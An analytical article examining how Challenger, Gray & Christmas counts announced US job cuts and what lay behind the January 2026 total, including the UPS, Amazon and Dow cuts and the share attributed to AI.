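# US job cuts announced in January 2026, the highest January total since 2009

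## How announced job cuts are counted

On 5 February 2026 the Chicago firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas published the *Challenger Report* (2026), its monthly count of the job cuts that US employers had announced. The January total was 108,435, 118% more than a year earlier and the highest for any January since 2009. The report also recorded employers' plans to hire 5,306 people, the fewest for any January in the firm's records. News outlets quote the report every month alongside the government's employment statistics, although the firm compiles it very differently.

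An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it will eliminate, whether or not anyone has lost a job yet. The January total drew attention partly for its size and partly because some employers gave artificial intelligence as the reason for their cuts. Some commentators took the total as a sign that employers expected a weak economy, and others as a sign that AI was already replacing workers. Sceptics thought employers were blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The firm's counting method determines how far the total can settle this disagreement.

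### The firm and its sources

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which means employers pay it to help the workers they dismiss find new jobs. It also sells executive coaching. James E. Challenger, a lawyer, started the firm in 1966, and the company describes it as the first outplacement firm in the United States. He became interested in the problems of dismissed workers after a law firm dismissed him in 1961 for taking time off, according to the company's obituary of him, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019). Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, now supplies most of the commentary that reporters quote.

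The firm makes money from layoffs, and the monthly report is good advertising. It usually comes out shortly before the government's own jobs report, when reporters are looking for labour-market news. The blog Statistical Ideas (2014), written by a former trader, called the marketing highly effective. This is a reason to examine the method closely, but it gives little reason to think the numbers run high, since the firm publicizes falls as well as rises. The headline of its *Challenger Report* for July 2026 announced that layoffs had plunged to their lowest monthly total in two years.

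The Challenger reports have no methods section, only short notes beneath the tables, so readers have to infer the method from examples. The exchange operator CME Group, in the notes to its calendar of economic releases, describes the count as "based on mass layoff data from state departments of labor". If that were right, the Challenger report would be little more than a summary of WARN notices. US law requires larger employers to give these advance warnings of mass layoffs and plant closings, and state agencies collect them.

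The firm's own reports include cuts that did not come from WARN notices. In July 2026 it counted 12 nursing positions at Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, and linked to a press release from the nurses' union and an article on the local news site Gothamist. Twelve jobs are too few to trigger a WARN notice. Cuts to the federal workforce were the largest item in the 2025 count, although federal agencies do not file WARN notices. Georgia's total for January 2026 was 31,415, against 267 a year earlier, almost certainly because the delivery company UPS, which has its headquarters there, had just announced 30,000 cuts. A count based on state filings would have spread those jobs across the country.

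When the author of Statistical Ideas telephoned the firm in 2014, he came away with a simpler picture: staff gather news about companies and sort it into tables. Marketplace's *October layoffs hit 20-year high, warning sign or routine reset?* (2025) likewise described the total as one of publicly announced cuts. State notices may well be among the places where the firm looks, but they cannot be the foundation of the count. (The CME Group note is not a careful document in other respects. It misprints the January total as 108,135.)

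### What goes into the total

The firm counts a cut in the month when the employer announces it, regardless of when it will take effect. If an employer gives a range or a multi-year plan, the firm records "the announced figure", according to a note to the July 2026 report. The *Challenger Report* for November 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026) listed 16,807 cuts at makers of consumer products, the most for that sector in any month since at least 2012. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year before. The November total seems to include all of a reduction that will take about four years.

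Not every announced cut ends in a dismissal. An employer may eliminate an unfilled position, spread the cuts over months, or drop the plan if business improves, as CME Group points out. It may also rely on attrition, not replacing people who leave. Challenger notes that some of the cuts are workers who will take early retirement or another inducement to leave, and its table of reasons lists 9,819 cuts under voluntary severance and buyouts in the first seven months of 2026. Economists who follow the series have long known that announcements and layoffs are different. Moeller (2009) noted the difference in *Challenger Layoffs Moderate Further*, as the wave of cuts that followed the 2008 financial crisis was subsiding.

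In its state tables, the firm assigns a cut to the place where the layoffs will happen or to the company's headquarters, depending on what the announcement mentions, so a state's total can include layoffs elsewhere. For example, the 2025 total of 303,778 job cuts for the District of Columbia makes sense only as a count of federal cuts across the country.

Each cut also has exactly one cited reason. The firm does not state this as a rule, but the January 2026 figures for contract loss, economic conditions, restructuring, closings, AI and the other reasons add up to exactly the month's total of 108,435. If an employer blames both weak sales and new software in the same announcement, the firm therefore has to choose one heading. The headings change with events, and in 2026 they included avian flu and the expiry of the tax credit for electric vehicles.

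Deciding which cuts to count under AI takes the most judgement, and the July 2026 report gives a rare look at how the firm does it. The payments company Visa linked a 7% reduction to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so the firm filed those cuts under AI. The Montefiore nurses were harder to classify because their union said the hospital was replacing people with AI software, while hospital leaders called that misleading. The software's maker advertises its AI tools. The firm put the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for cases where an employer names new technology as the main cause and only alludes to AI. In 2025 that category held 20,219 cuts, compared with 54,836 under AI. Filing them all under AI would have raised that year's AI figure by more than a third.

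In every case the firm starts from what people said about the cut. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), the count reflects the reasons employers give and is not an independent measure of what drove each decision. It therefore shows that a cut was attributed to AI, but does not show whether a machine now does the work.

Finally, the firm does not adjust its figures for the time of year, unlike government statisticians, who adjust most of theirs. CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* explained that companies often cut jobs in January to meet financial targets for the year ahead. Long-run averages show the pattern, with employers announcing an average of 207,756 cuts in the first quarter and 176,025 in the third from 1989 to 2025. The 205% jump from December 2025 to January 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the trend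 in job cuts. Comparing January with other Januaries is better, though one very large announcement can still distort the result.

### How far back the records go

The series on job cuts begins in 1989, and its early figures are rough. Statistical Ideas traced the first figures to a predecessor organisation, and the total for the first quarter of 1989 is only 9,850. The 1992 total is exactly 500,000, marked with an asterisk, and that year's last two quarters differ by one job (151,849 and 151,850). These two figures look very much like a single estimate split in half. The problems with the early data don't affect a comparison with 2009, but they may affect rankings of all years since 1989.

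Hiring plans are jobs that employers publicly say they intend to fill. According to the February 2026 report, Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking them in 2009, but a September 2024 headline on the firm's website gave the start as 2005. Someone at the firm told Statistical Ideas in 2014 that "it's not a very comprehensive listing." Coverage is limited because most employers fill jobs without announcing anything.

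The counts have listed AI as a separate reason for cuts only since 2023, so the absence of AI-attributed cuts before then does not show how many jobs employers had automated.

### The official measures

The closest government counterpart is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency for labour data, asks a sample of about 21,000 workplaces how many openings they have, how many people they hired and how many left. The BLS divides the departures into three groups: quits, layoffs and discharges, and a remainder that includes retirements. "Layoffs and discharges" covers every departure that the employer initiated, including firings for poor performance and the end of seasonal jobs as well as mass layoffs.

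The JOLTS estimate of layoffs and discharges has run at roughly 1.7 million a month in recent years. The 108,435 cuts announced in January 2026 equal about 6% of that, but they are not a true share of it, because some of the announced positions were vacant, or will disappear through retirement, or will be cut much later. US employers lay off many workers even in good times, mostly in small numbers and without press coverage, and the JOLTS estimate can move by 100,000 from one month to the next without drawing much comment. JOLTS data arrive later than Challenger's. The JOLTS release that HR Dive compared with the January Challenger report came out the same week but covered December.

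The Labor Department publishes weekly figures on initial claims, which are new applications for unemployment benefits from people who have actually lost work. Claims rose by 22,000 to 231,000 in the week ending 31 January 2026, Capital Brief reported. That was more than twice the number of job cuts announced in the entire month. Claims don't include workers who do not qualify for benefits or never apply, and people with severance pay may apply late.

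Payroll employment is the number of jobs on employers' payrolls, which the BLS estimates from a large monthly survey of businesses and government agencies. News reports focus on the net change, which can fall because employers dismissed more people or because they hired fewer. Readers cannot tell which happened from the net change alone.

The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of households. It is the share of the labour force without work. To count as unemployed, a person must generally be available for a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. Someone who stops looking drops out of the calculation, which is one way the rate can fall in a bad month. The unemployment rate and the count of jobs can therefore give conflicting signals. In November 2026 employers cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps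 News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

WARN notices are legal filings rather than estimates. An employer with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice before it closes a site or lays off a large group there. The usual minimum is 50 people, so small layoffs do not appear. Each notice names the company and the site where jobs will be cut, which no BLS survey does. Each state keeps its own records, so a national count such as LayoffTracker.us (2026) has to combine them.

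The BLS published a monthly series on mass layoffs, with detail by industry and region, until budget cuts ended it in 2013. Statistical Ideas judged it more reliable than the Challenger count and quicker to signal trouble. After the series ended, the Challenger report had little competition as a ready-made national tally of large cuts. The report became more prominent in the autumn of 2025, when a government shutdown delayed the official jobs figures and reporters had to rely on private ones.

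### The position at the end of 2025

Employers announced 1,206,374 job cuts in 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* of 8 January 2026, 58% more than in 2024 and the most since the pandemic year of 2020. The firm attributed 293,753 of them, nearly a quarter, to "DOGE Actions", its category for cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors under the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. It attributed another 20,976 to the loss of federal money at companies and non-profits. Without these two groups, the total would have been about 892,000, still 17% above the 2024 total. AI accounted for 54,836 cuts, or under 5%, far fewer than economic conditions (253,206), closings (191,480) or restructuring (133,611).

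Employers announced plans to hire 507,647 people, down 34% from 2024 and the fewest since 2010. Of these, 372,520 were for seasonal jobs announced in the fourth quarter, the fewest since the firm began tracking seasonal hiring in 2012. That left only about 135,000 other planned hires for the year.

Federal reductions raised the first-quarter total, and a burst of corporate announcements in October produced the highest fourth-quarter total since 2008. Employers then announced 35,553 cuts in December, the fewest in any month since July 2024. Four weeks before the January total came out, Andy Challenger said that the low December figure, together with higher hiring plans, was "a positive sign".

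## The companies and industries behind the January cuts

After a quiet December, the delivery company UPS, Amazon and the chemical maker Dow announced a combined 50,500 or so job cuts on three consecutive days at the end of January 2026, nearly half of the month's total of 108,435. UPS and Amazon were continuing reductions they had begun in 2025.

### The industry table

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts employers into 30 industries. The table below lists the five with the most cuts in the firm's *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026) and gives a combined total for the rest.

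| Industry | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 1,412 | 31,243 | +29,831 |
| Technology | 7,488 | 22,291 | +14,803 |
| Health care and health products | 2,876 | 17,107 | +14,231 |
| Chemicals | 1,724 | 4,701 | +2,977 |
| Finance | 4,529 | 3,635 | −894 |
| The other 25 industries | 31,766 | 29,458 | −2,308 |
| Total | 49,795 | 108,435 | +58,640 |

Transportation, technology and health care accounted for the entire increase from January 2025. Their cuts rose by 58,865, while the other 27 industries together announced 225 fewer. Finance reached the top five even though its cuts fell by a fifth. Retailers announced 3,193 cuts, half as many as a year earlier, and the car industry announced 2,635, down from 4,549. Cuts rose sharply in a few small categories: from 82 to 2,751 in aerospace and defence, and from 54 to 948 at non-profits.

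UPS (30,000) and Amazon (16,000) account for 42% of the announced cuts. The remaining 62,435 are still 25% more than the total for January 2025, and the increase would be larger if the two biggest announcements were also removed from that month. Health care accounts for all of the 25% increase. Without health care, the January 2025 total falls to 46,919, and the January 2026 total, still excluding UPS and Amazon, falls to 45,328.

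The jump came from two companies and one industry. The smaller total without them doesn't prove that employers elsewhere were confident, because removing the largest items shrinks any total.

### UPS

UPS made the largest announcement, which followed from its January 2025 plan to halve the number of parcels it carried for Amazon, its biggest customer, by the middle of 2026. Management called the work "extraordinarily dilutive" to margins, CP24 (2026) reported, meaning that it lowered the company's average profit rate. Amazon was also becoming a rival in delivery. UPS reduced its Amazon volume by about 1 million parcels a day in 2025 and planned to cut another million a day in 2026.

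Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed the UPS job cuts to the company "severing ties with Amazon", which overstates what happened. UPS planned to keep about half of its Amazon business, and Amazon was still its largest customer in October 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *UPS raises annual forecasts as higher-margin parcels drive quarterly profit beat* (2026). Challenger also evidently listed the cuts under "contract loss", which is an odd description because UPS chose to give up the parcels.

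On an earnings call on 27 January, UPS executives said the company planned to cut about 25 million working hours and up to 30,000 operational positions, including drivers and package handlers, in 2026 as it handled fewer parcels. It also planned to close 24 buildings in the first half of the year and was reviewing others for closure. UPS expected these measures to save $3 billion in total.

UPS made larger cuts in 2025, the first year of the programme, when it removed 26.9 million hours and 48,000 positions, 15,000 of them seasonal, and closed 93 buildings. In January it announced a second round of "up to 30,000" cuts, and Challenger recorded the maximum of 30,000.

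Weak demand played some part. CP24 reported that UPS and its competitor FedEx had both been struggling with soft demand. UPS's average daily volume in the US fell by 10.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but more than half of that fall came from Amazon parcels and other cheap online-shopping deliveries that UPS had deliberately given up. Carol Tomé, the chief executive, told investors she expected the American small-parcel market outside Amazon to grow slightly in 2026.

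#### Buyouts, attrition and dismissals

UPS said it would cut the 30,000 jobs through attrition and a buyout offer to full-time drivers. Brian Dykes, the finance chief, said that layoffs were not planned. Bloomberg's *UPS to Cut Another 30,000 Jobs in Sweeping Cost-Savings Push* (2026) reported that the cuts would come "largely" from those two sources, which left room for layoffs. According to FreightWaves' *UPS begins notifying delivery drivers about optional buyout program*, UPS later indicated that it might lay off drivers if too few accepted the buyout, and it was already using layoffs as well as attrition to reduce warehouse staff at the sites it was closing.

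The buyouts led to a dispute with the Teamsters, the union that represents the drivers. In the autumn of 2025, UPS had offered drivers $1,800 for each year of service, with a minimum of $10,000, and about 3,000 had accepted. In late February 2026, it offered about 105,000 drivers $150,000 each. The union said UPS was breaching the 2023 contract by bargaining directly with workers over their jobs. It failed to stop the offer in federal court but pursued the matter through the contract's grievance procedure, and on 24 March UPS withdrew the offer in 13 central states.

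The two sides then settled, according to FreightWaves' *UPS to cap driver buyouts at 7,500 after Teamster pushback*. UPS could offer buyouts in every state, but to no more than 7,500 drivers, chosen by seniority. It also agreed to offer no other severance programme before the contract expires on 31 July 2028.

The cap left at least 22,500 positions to remove in other ways, and attrition could plausibly account for most of them. UPS had about 460,000 employees in October (Yamanouchi, 2026, *Georgia-based shipping giant UPS raises outlook, boosts quarterly revenue*), so those positions are only about 5% of its workforce. Many large employers lose a bigger share of their staff every year through attrition alone.

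#### What had happened by late 2026

UPS carried out the plan more or less on schedule. By the spring it had accepted roughly 7,500 buyouts and had nearly 25,000 fewer operational positions than a year before, according to a summary on the investment site MarketBeat. In July UPS (2026) told investors that it had finished reducing its Amazon deliveries. It had closed 45 buildings in six months, compared with the 24 it had named in January, and had nearly 30,000 fewer operational positions than in the first half of 2025.

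That last figure is a comparison with early 2025, so it also includes positions removed later that year, and UPS may not have made all 30,000 of the cuts announced in January by then. But Dykes expected the reductions of 2025 and 2026 to total nearly 78,000, the 48,000 from 2025 plus the full 30,000.

UPS's accounts leave little doubt about the buyouts. In its earnings statement of 28 July, UPS (2026) reported a quarterly operating profit of $930 million, or $2.1 billion before one-off charges, mainly the cost of paying employees to leave. The difference is roughly $1.2 billion, close to the $1.125 billion total for 7,500 payments of $150,000.

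By October, UPS was growing again in the business it wanted to keep. It raised its forecasts for the second quarter in a row and planned to hire 100,000 seasonal workers for the holidays, according to *UPS CFO on the strategic overhaul behind a $22.9 billion quarter* (Estrada, 2026). These temporary jobs do not replace the positions it had cut.

Automation also contributed to the cuts at UPS. In mid-2026, about 68.5% of the company's American volume passed through automated buildings, up from 64% a year earlier, and each parcel cost about 28% less to handle there than elsewhere. UPS reported only a single figure for positions removed, so it is hard to separate the jobs lost to automation from those lost to lower parcel volume.

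Some of the work behind the 30,000 UPS positions probably moved to other employers, a shift that the Challenger count of job cuts does not measure. Amazon has its own drivers who could deliver the parcels UPS gave up, and in early 2026 UPS was also handing the last leg of its economy service to the US Postal Service.

Few other transport companies announced large cuts in 2026. The industry had announced 45,685 cuts by the end of November, according to Blumenfeld, and more than two-thirds of them came in January.

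### Amazon and the technology industry

Amazon's cuts, by contrast, fell on corporate staff. On 28 January Beth Galetti, the senior vice-president in charge of personnel, told staff that the company was eliminating approximately 16,000 roles, in a message Amazon (2026) published that day. These corporate jobs were in cloud computing, retail, human resources and media around the world, according to Dabo (2026). The industry table lists employers by their main business, so the technology total includes many people who do not work on technology.

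Galetti did not say how many of the roles were in the United States. Challenger counted all 16,000, so the national total includes an unknown number of jobs abroad. Galetti said most US-based employees would have 90 days to look for another position inside the company. Those who found one stayed, so probably fewer than 16,000 people left.

She said Amazon wanted fewer layers of management and less bureaucracy, and that some teams had not finished the changes others had made in October 2025. The company had cut 14,000 corporate jobs in that earlier round, and business was booming, according to ABC News' *Amazon to reduce workforce by 16,000, company says in email to staff* (2026). Dabo treated the two rounds as one plan to cut close to 30,000 white-collar jobs after rapid expansion during the pandemic.

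Galetti did not mention AI as a reason. Andy Challenger similarly thought the cuts were due more to overhiring and surplus layers than to new technology, although he noted that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said AI would lead to job losses in the coming years. A company's message to staff is not neutral evidence of its motives. Still, Amazon's results make falling sales an unlikely motive, and a company that wanted credit for using AI would presumably have mentioned it.

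Galetti also wrote that Amazon did not plan regular rounds of broad cuts and would keep hiring in areas it considered strategic.

Other technology employers announced 6,291 cuts in January. Pinterest, the image-sharing service, was one of the smaller cases but drew attention because it linked its cuts to AI. It said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would cut less than 15% of its workforce while moving resources to teams that worked on AI. The cuts amounted to several hundred jobs.

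Unlike transport companies, technology companies kept cutting jobs after January. Blumenfeld put the industry's total at 178,450 by the end of November, more than a quarter of all the cuts announced in 2026. The industry averaged about 15,600 cuts a month after January, roughly as many as Amazon had announced in one day.

### Dow

Dow announced far fewer cuts than UPS, but its roughly 4,500 roles were about 13% of a workforce of 34,600, around twice the share that UPS planned to remove. They made up nearly all of the chemical industry's 4,701 cuts, the industry's highest monthly total since February 2016, when Dow was merging with its rival DuPont.

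The cuts were part of Transform to Outperform, a programme Dow (2026) announced on 29 January. Dow aimed to add at least $2 billion to earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from higher productivity and the rest from growth. It said it would achieve this "in part by utilizing AI and automation".

Later coverage relied heavily on that phrase, but Dow's statement also said the company planned to simplify its processes and reset its costs. The new programme came on top of an earlier one meant to save $1 billion, and Jim Fitterling, the chief executive, referred to a prolonged trough in the industry. The trade publication Manufacturing Dive described the plan as a cost-savings programme, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas mentioned only the shift to AI and automation. Dow never said how many of the 4,500 roles depended on new software,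 and a chemical maker in a long slump might well have cut many of them anyway.

Dow expected $500 million of the gain in 2026, $1.2 billion in 2027 and the last $300 million in 2028. It set aside $600 million to $800 million for severance, or $133,000 to $178,000 per role. Most of the programme's one-off costs were due in 2026 and the rest in 2027, so the departures were probably spread over those two years. Dow has factories in 29 countries and said it would consult locally before acting, which local laws often require. As with Amazon, an unknown share of the cuts fell outside the United States.

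### Hospitals and other health employers

Hospitals, other care providers and makers of health products announced 17,107 cuts, the most since April 2020, when the pandemic forced hospitals to postpone much of their routine work. Health care ranked third for cuts among the industries in the table, but it is the hardest part of the January total to check because Challenger, Gray & Christmas named none of the employers.

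Andy Challenger blamed higher wage and supply costs and lower payments to hospitals from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Hospitals can try to negotiate higher prices with private insurers, but they have little say over what the public programmes pay. When wages rise faster than those payments, hospitals have to find the money elsewhere, and staff are their largest expense. Challenger said some employers were also cutting pay and benefits.

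These pressures build up over years, so they better explain why hospitals might be short of money than why cuts jumped in a single month. The January pace did not continue. Blumenfeld counted 45,082 cuts in the industry by the end of November, 38% of them in January. That total was 7% lower than in the same months of 2025. From February to November, the industry averaged about 2,800 cuts a month, compared with about 4,600 in the same period of 2025. The 7,345 cuts announced in November, which the firm linked to changes to Medicare, were the most in any month since January.

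### Why Georgia, Michigan and Washington led the states

The state table is even more lopsided than the industry table. Three states account for 70,655 of the cuts, or 65%.

| State | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 267 | 31,415 |
| Michigan | 2,923 | 19,714 |
| Washington | 2,667 | 19,526 |
| California | 11,862 | 8,286 |
| New York | 1,258 | 4,895 |
| All others, with the District of Columbia | 30,818 | 24,599 |

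Georgia would have had about 1,400 job cuts without those at UPS, which the firm counted at the company's headquarters. Washington's total includes cuts at Seattle-based Amazon and would have been about 3,500 without them.

Michigan's total is harder to explain, because the 4,500 cuts at Dow, which is based in Midland, leave about 15,200 unaccounted for. The car industry announced only 2,635 cuts nationwide, too few to make up the difference. UPS and Amazon are almost certainly counted in Georgia and Washington, which leaves health care as the only industry with enough cuts. The most likely explanation is a large health care employer with its head office in Michigan and staff in several states. This is a guess from two tables, and the firm that compiled them published nothing to confirm it.

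The table's figure for Michigan, 19,714, counts planned job cuts, many of them for later in the year or for other places. Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026) reported it as jobs the state had lost that month, and set it beside President Trump's claim, on a recent visit to Detroit, that tariffs were helping the local car industry. The figure can't show whether that claim is true, because it counts plans and because the car industry's cuts across the country were lower than in January 2025.

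Employers outside the three leading states announced 37,780 cuts, 14% fewer than a year earlier. Counting cuts in the state where the employer is headquartered overstates that fall, since some of the UPS and Amazon jobs were in the other states.

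## The reasons employers gave

Employers blamed artificial intelligence for 7,624 of the January cuts, or 7%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026). They blamed contract loss and economic conditions for about four times as many cuts each.

| Cited reason | January 2026 | Share | All of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract loss | 30,784 | 28.4% | 16,797 | 1.4% |
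| Market and economic conditions | 28,392 | 26.2% | 253,206 | 21.0% |
| Restructuring | 20,044 | 18.5% | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Closings | 12,738 | 11.7% | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 7,624 | 7.0% | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| Cost-cutting | 3,832 | 3.5% | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Downturn in demand | 2,172 | 2.0% | 9,802 | 0.8% |
| Tariffs | 294 | 0.3% | 7,908 | 0.7% |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | 0 | 0% | 20,219 | 1.7% |
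| DOGE Actions | 0 | 0% | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| All other reasons | 2,555 | 2.4% | 143,370 | 11.9% |

Contract loss went from a minor reason in 2025 to the largest in January because of UPS, which accounts for 30,000 of the 30,784 contract-loss cuts. Without UPS, the January total falls to 78,435, and the shares for other reasons rise to 9.7% for AI (7,624 cuts), 36% for economic conditions and 26% for restructuring.

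The 2025 shares need a similar correction because federal cuts made up almost a quarter of that year's total. Without the DOGE Actions heading, AI accounted for 6.0% of the 2025 cuts and economic conditions for 27.7%. Both shares were higher in January, and the share for economic conditions rose more. Some of the increase is automatic, because removing a month's largest item raises every other share.

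### Causes and actions

Some headings name a cause, while others only describe what the employer did. The broadest cause is market and economic conditions. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025) links cuts under that heading to uncertainty, inflation, tariffs and shifting demand. Tariffs and falling demand also have their own headings. The 294 cuts listed under tariffs are probably only those for which an employer specifically blamed tariffs, and they are a poor guide to how many jobs tariffs eliminated.

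Citing a closing as the reason for job cuts leaves the underlying cause unclear. An employer may close a shop, a factory or a single department because sales are weak, the work is moving elsewhere or machines now do it. "Restructuring" and "cost-cutting" are just as vague about causes, and they overlap. The 800 cuts Home Depot announced in January to improve efficiency could reasonably go under either.

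Closings, restructuring and cost-cutting account for 36,614 of the January cuts, or 34%. These categories don't show whether the employer feared a weak economy, had automated the work or wanted higher profits.

### A possible error under economic conditions

The largest cut listed under economic conditions was probably at Trinity Health, a Catholic non-profit hospital system based in Livonia, Michigan, though Challenger, Gray & Christmas may have miscounted it. In January, Trinity laid off 10.5% of its revenue cycle management staff, who handle billing and payments, and gave their work to an outside vendor. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that Trinity faced low payments for care, higher supply and drug costs, staff shortages and federal funding cuts. Andy Challenger gave similar reasons for the month's health care cuts in general.

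Trinity employs 133,000 people in all, according to a later Healthcare Dive article, and 10.5% of that is 13,965, far more than a tenth of one department. Counting 13,965 cuts at Trinity would explain two oddities in the January tables. Together with Dow's 4,500 cuts, they would account for 18,465 of the 19,714 in Michigan. They would also leave 3,142 cuts at all other health care employers, close to the industry's 2,876 in January 2025.

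This would also fit the table of reasons. UPS's cuts accounted for the contract loss total, Amazon's 16,000 almost certainly made up most of restructuring, and closings came to only 12,738. That left economic conditions as the only category that could include another 14,000 cuts.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas most likely applied Trinity's percentage to the whole workforce by mistake. If so, employers never planned most of those 14,000 cuts. The number of cuts attributed to economic conditions would fall by half, to about 14,400, and the January total would fall to about 94,500. This is an inference from matching numbers, and another Michigan health care employer could be responsible. The firm had not changed its January total by August, when it published *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026).

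### How Amazon and UPS changed headings

Andy Challenger did not think AI was the main reason for Amazon's January job cuts, but his firm seems to have attributed the company's previous round of 14,000 cuts to AI.

Amazon announced that round in October 2025. For that month, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million* (2025) lists 31,039 cuts under AI and 7,588 under restructuring. The restructuring figure is too small to include Amazon's cuts. The report does not name the employers behind either figure, but John Challenger, the firm's chief executive, spoke at the time of "potentially 30,000 from Amazon" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

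An entry of 30,000 would fit the October tables well. It would leave 3,281 cuts at other technology companies and 1,039 other cuts under AI. If the firm had entered 14,000 instead, other technology companies would have announced 19,281 cuts, more than three times the industry's total for September. AI was also the only heading with a total large enough to include 30,000 cuts, apart from cost-cutting, where UPS accounted for nearly all of the total. The choice of heading is plausible given press coverage, since Mena (2025), in *Layoff Announcements Surged Last Month*, named Amazon and Target among companies with major layoffs and noted that several had cited AI.

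The firm therefore appears to have listed two rounds of the same reduction under different reasons, which greatly affected the AI figures. Counting the January round under AI as well would have raised that month's AI total to 23,624, or 22% of all cuts that month. If the firm had instead listed the October round under restructuring, the AI total for 2025 would have fallen to about 25,000, less than half the published figure.

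If the firm recorded 30,000 job cuts for Amazon in October, it would have counted the January cuts twice, because Amazon's two rounds of 14,000 and 16,000 add up to exactly 30,000.

The reason listed for UPS's cuts also changed, from cost-cutting in October 2025 to contract loss in January. In October the company disclosed that it was removing 48,000 positions that year. Only cost-cutting, with 50,437 cuts that month, had a total large enough to include most of them, while contract loss had just 1,185. But UPS was already giving up Amazon's parcels in 2025, so the October and January cuts had much the same cause.

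### Cuts that were "possibly AI"

The heading "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which Challenger, Gray & Christmas later used for the Montefiore nurses, matters most for comparisons with early 2025. The firm's *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) attributed 20,000 cuts to technological updates and only 75 explicitly to AI. The round number suggests that one very large announcement made up most of the category.

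Andy Challenger suspected that some of these cuts were really due to AI. He told the trade publication CFO Dive that employers were using the term "technological update" more often than at any time in the past decade, and that some might be avoiding mentioning AI because they did not want the press coverage.

The pattern then reversed. By the end of July, cuts attributed to technological updates had reached 20,219 and those attributed to AI had jumped to 10,375, according to Fortune (2025). Over the rest of the year, the firm attributed another 44,461 cuts to AI and no more to technological updates. Employers may have become readier to name AI, or the firm may have become readier to use the AI heading. Either change would raise the AI total even if companies' use of the technology stayed the same.

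Econbrowser's *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), a post on an economics blog, allowed for this by counting every technological update as AI. That raises the 2025 share from 4.5% to 6.2%, which the post called a deliberately generous estimate. The January share stays at 7% because the firm attributed no cuts to technological updates that month. On this broader measure, the share rose by less than one percentage point. If federal cuts are excluded from the 2025 total, the share fell from 8.2% to 7%.

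The January table also had no heading for automation without AI, so cuts an employer made because it installed conventional machinery would have been counted under another reason. Challenger, Gray & Christmas later added that heading, which had 1,353 cuts by the end of May, according to the firm's *AI Drives May Cuts to 97,006, Highest May Total Since 2020* (2026).

### Who made up the 7,624

The firm did not publish a list of the employers behind its January AI figure, but news reports identify most of the likely ones. The table below is a reconstruction, with figures from iTiger's *Corporate America continues job cuts in 2026 in efficiency push* (2026), a reposted Reuters list of job cuts.

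| Employer | Announced cuts | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dow | 4,500 | AI and automation as part of a productivity programme |
| Autodesk, a maker of design software | About 1,000 | Moving spending to AI and its cloud platform |
| Pinterest | Fewer than 780 | Moving resources to AI roles and strategy |
| Angi, an online marketplace for home repairs | About 350 | Efficiency improvements from AI |
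| Not identified | About 1,000 | Unknown |

Dow is the most certain member of the AI group because it linked its cuts to AI and automation. Those cuts would not have fit under restructuring, which had only 4,044 cuts left after Amazon's were counted, or under cost-cutting, which totaled 3,832. The other three companies probably belong in the group too, because they named AI as a reason and no other category in the table fits them as well.

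The unidentified cuts did not come from hospitals. Up to July 2026, the firm had attributed only one set of health care cuts to AI, 39 jobs at a California telehealth company in October 2025. Nike's 775 January cuts would account for most of the gap, but Nike is a weak candidate because the Reuters list attributes them to consolidating its operations.

Dow alone accounts for 59% of the January cuts attributed to AI and for most of the rise from December, when Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142 such cuts (*Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months*, 2026). A monthly total this small depends heavily on whether one large company mentions AI.

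These employers also meant different things by citing AI. Autodesk and Pinterest were moving money towards AI. A company can do this without automating the work of the people who left, for example by cutting sales staff to pay for AI engineers. Of the four identified employers, only Angi gave efficiency from AI as its main reason, and it made less than 5% of the 7,624 cuts.

A single heading can leave out much of the reason for a company's cuts. At Dow, for example, AI was only one part of a plan to save money during a slump in its industry. The company had already announced 1,500 cuts in January 2025 and another 800 that summer, according to ClickOrlando's *Layoffs are piling up, heightening worker anxiety* (2026).

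The firm could reasonably have filed Dow's cuts under economic conditions, restructuring or cost-cutting instead of AI. Any of these would have reduced the AI total to 3,124, or 2.9% of the January cuts.

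## The lowest January hiring plans on record

Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported 5,306 planned hires for January 2026, the lowest January total on record. That was 13% below the total a year earlier and 49% below December's. Together with the month's job cuts, the figure suggested that employers were cutting staff and had little intention of replacing them. But the hiring figure is much weaker evidence than the count of cuts, because so few employers contribute to it.

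The record was only 70 planned hires below the previous January low of 5,376. Challenger, Gray & Christmas dated that low to 2023 in the text of its report, but the firm's table puts it in January 2024 and gives 32,764 for January 2023. The table is almost certainly right, since it matches the total for the first four months of 2024 that CME Group (2025) published.

| Year | Planned hires, January | September and October | Whole year |
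|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 136,501 | 460,113 | 1,100,654 |
| 2018 | 41,890 | 726,335 | 1,018,428 |
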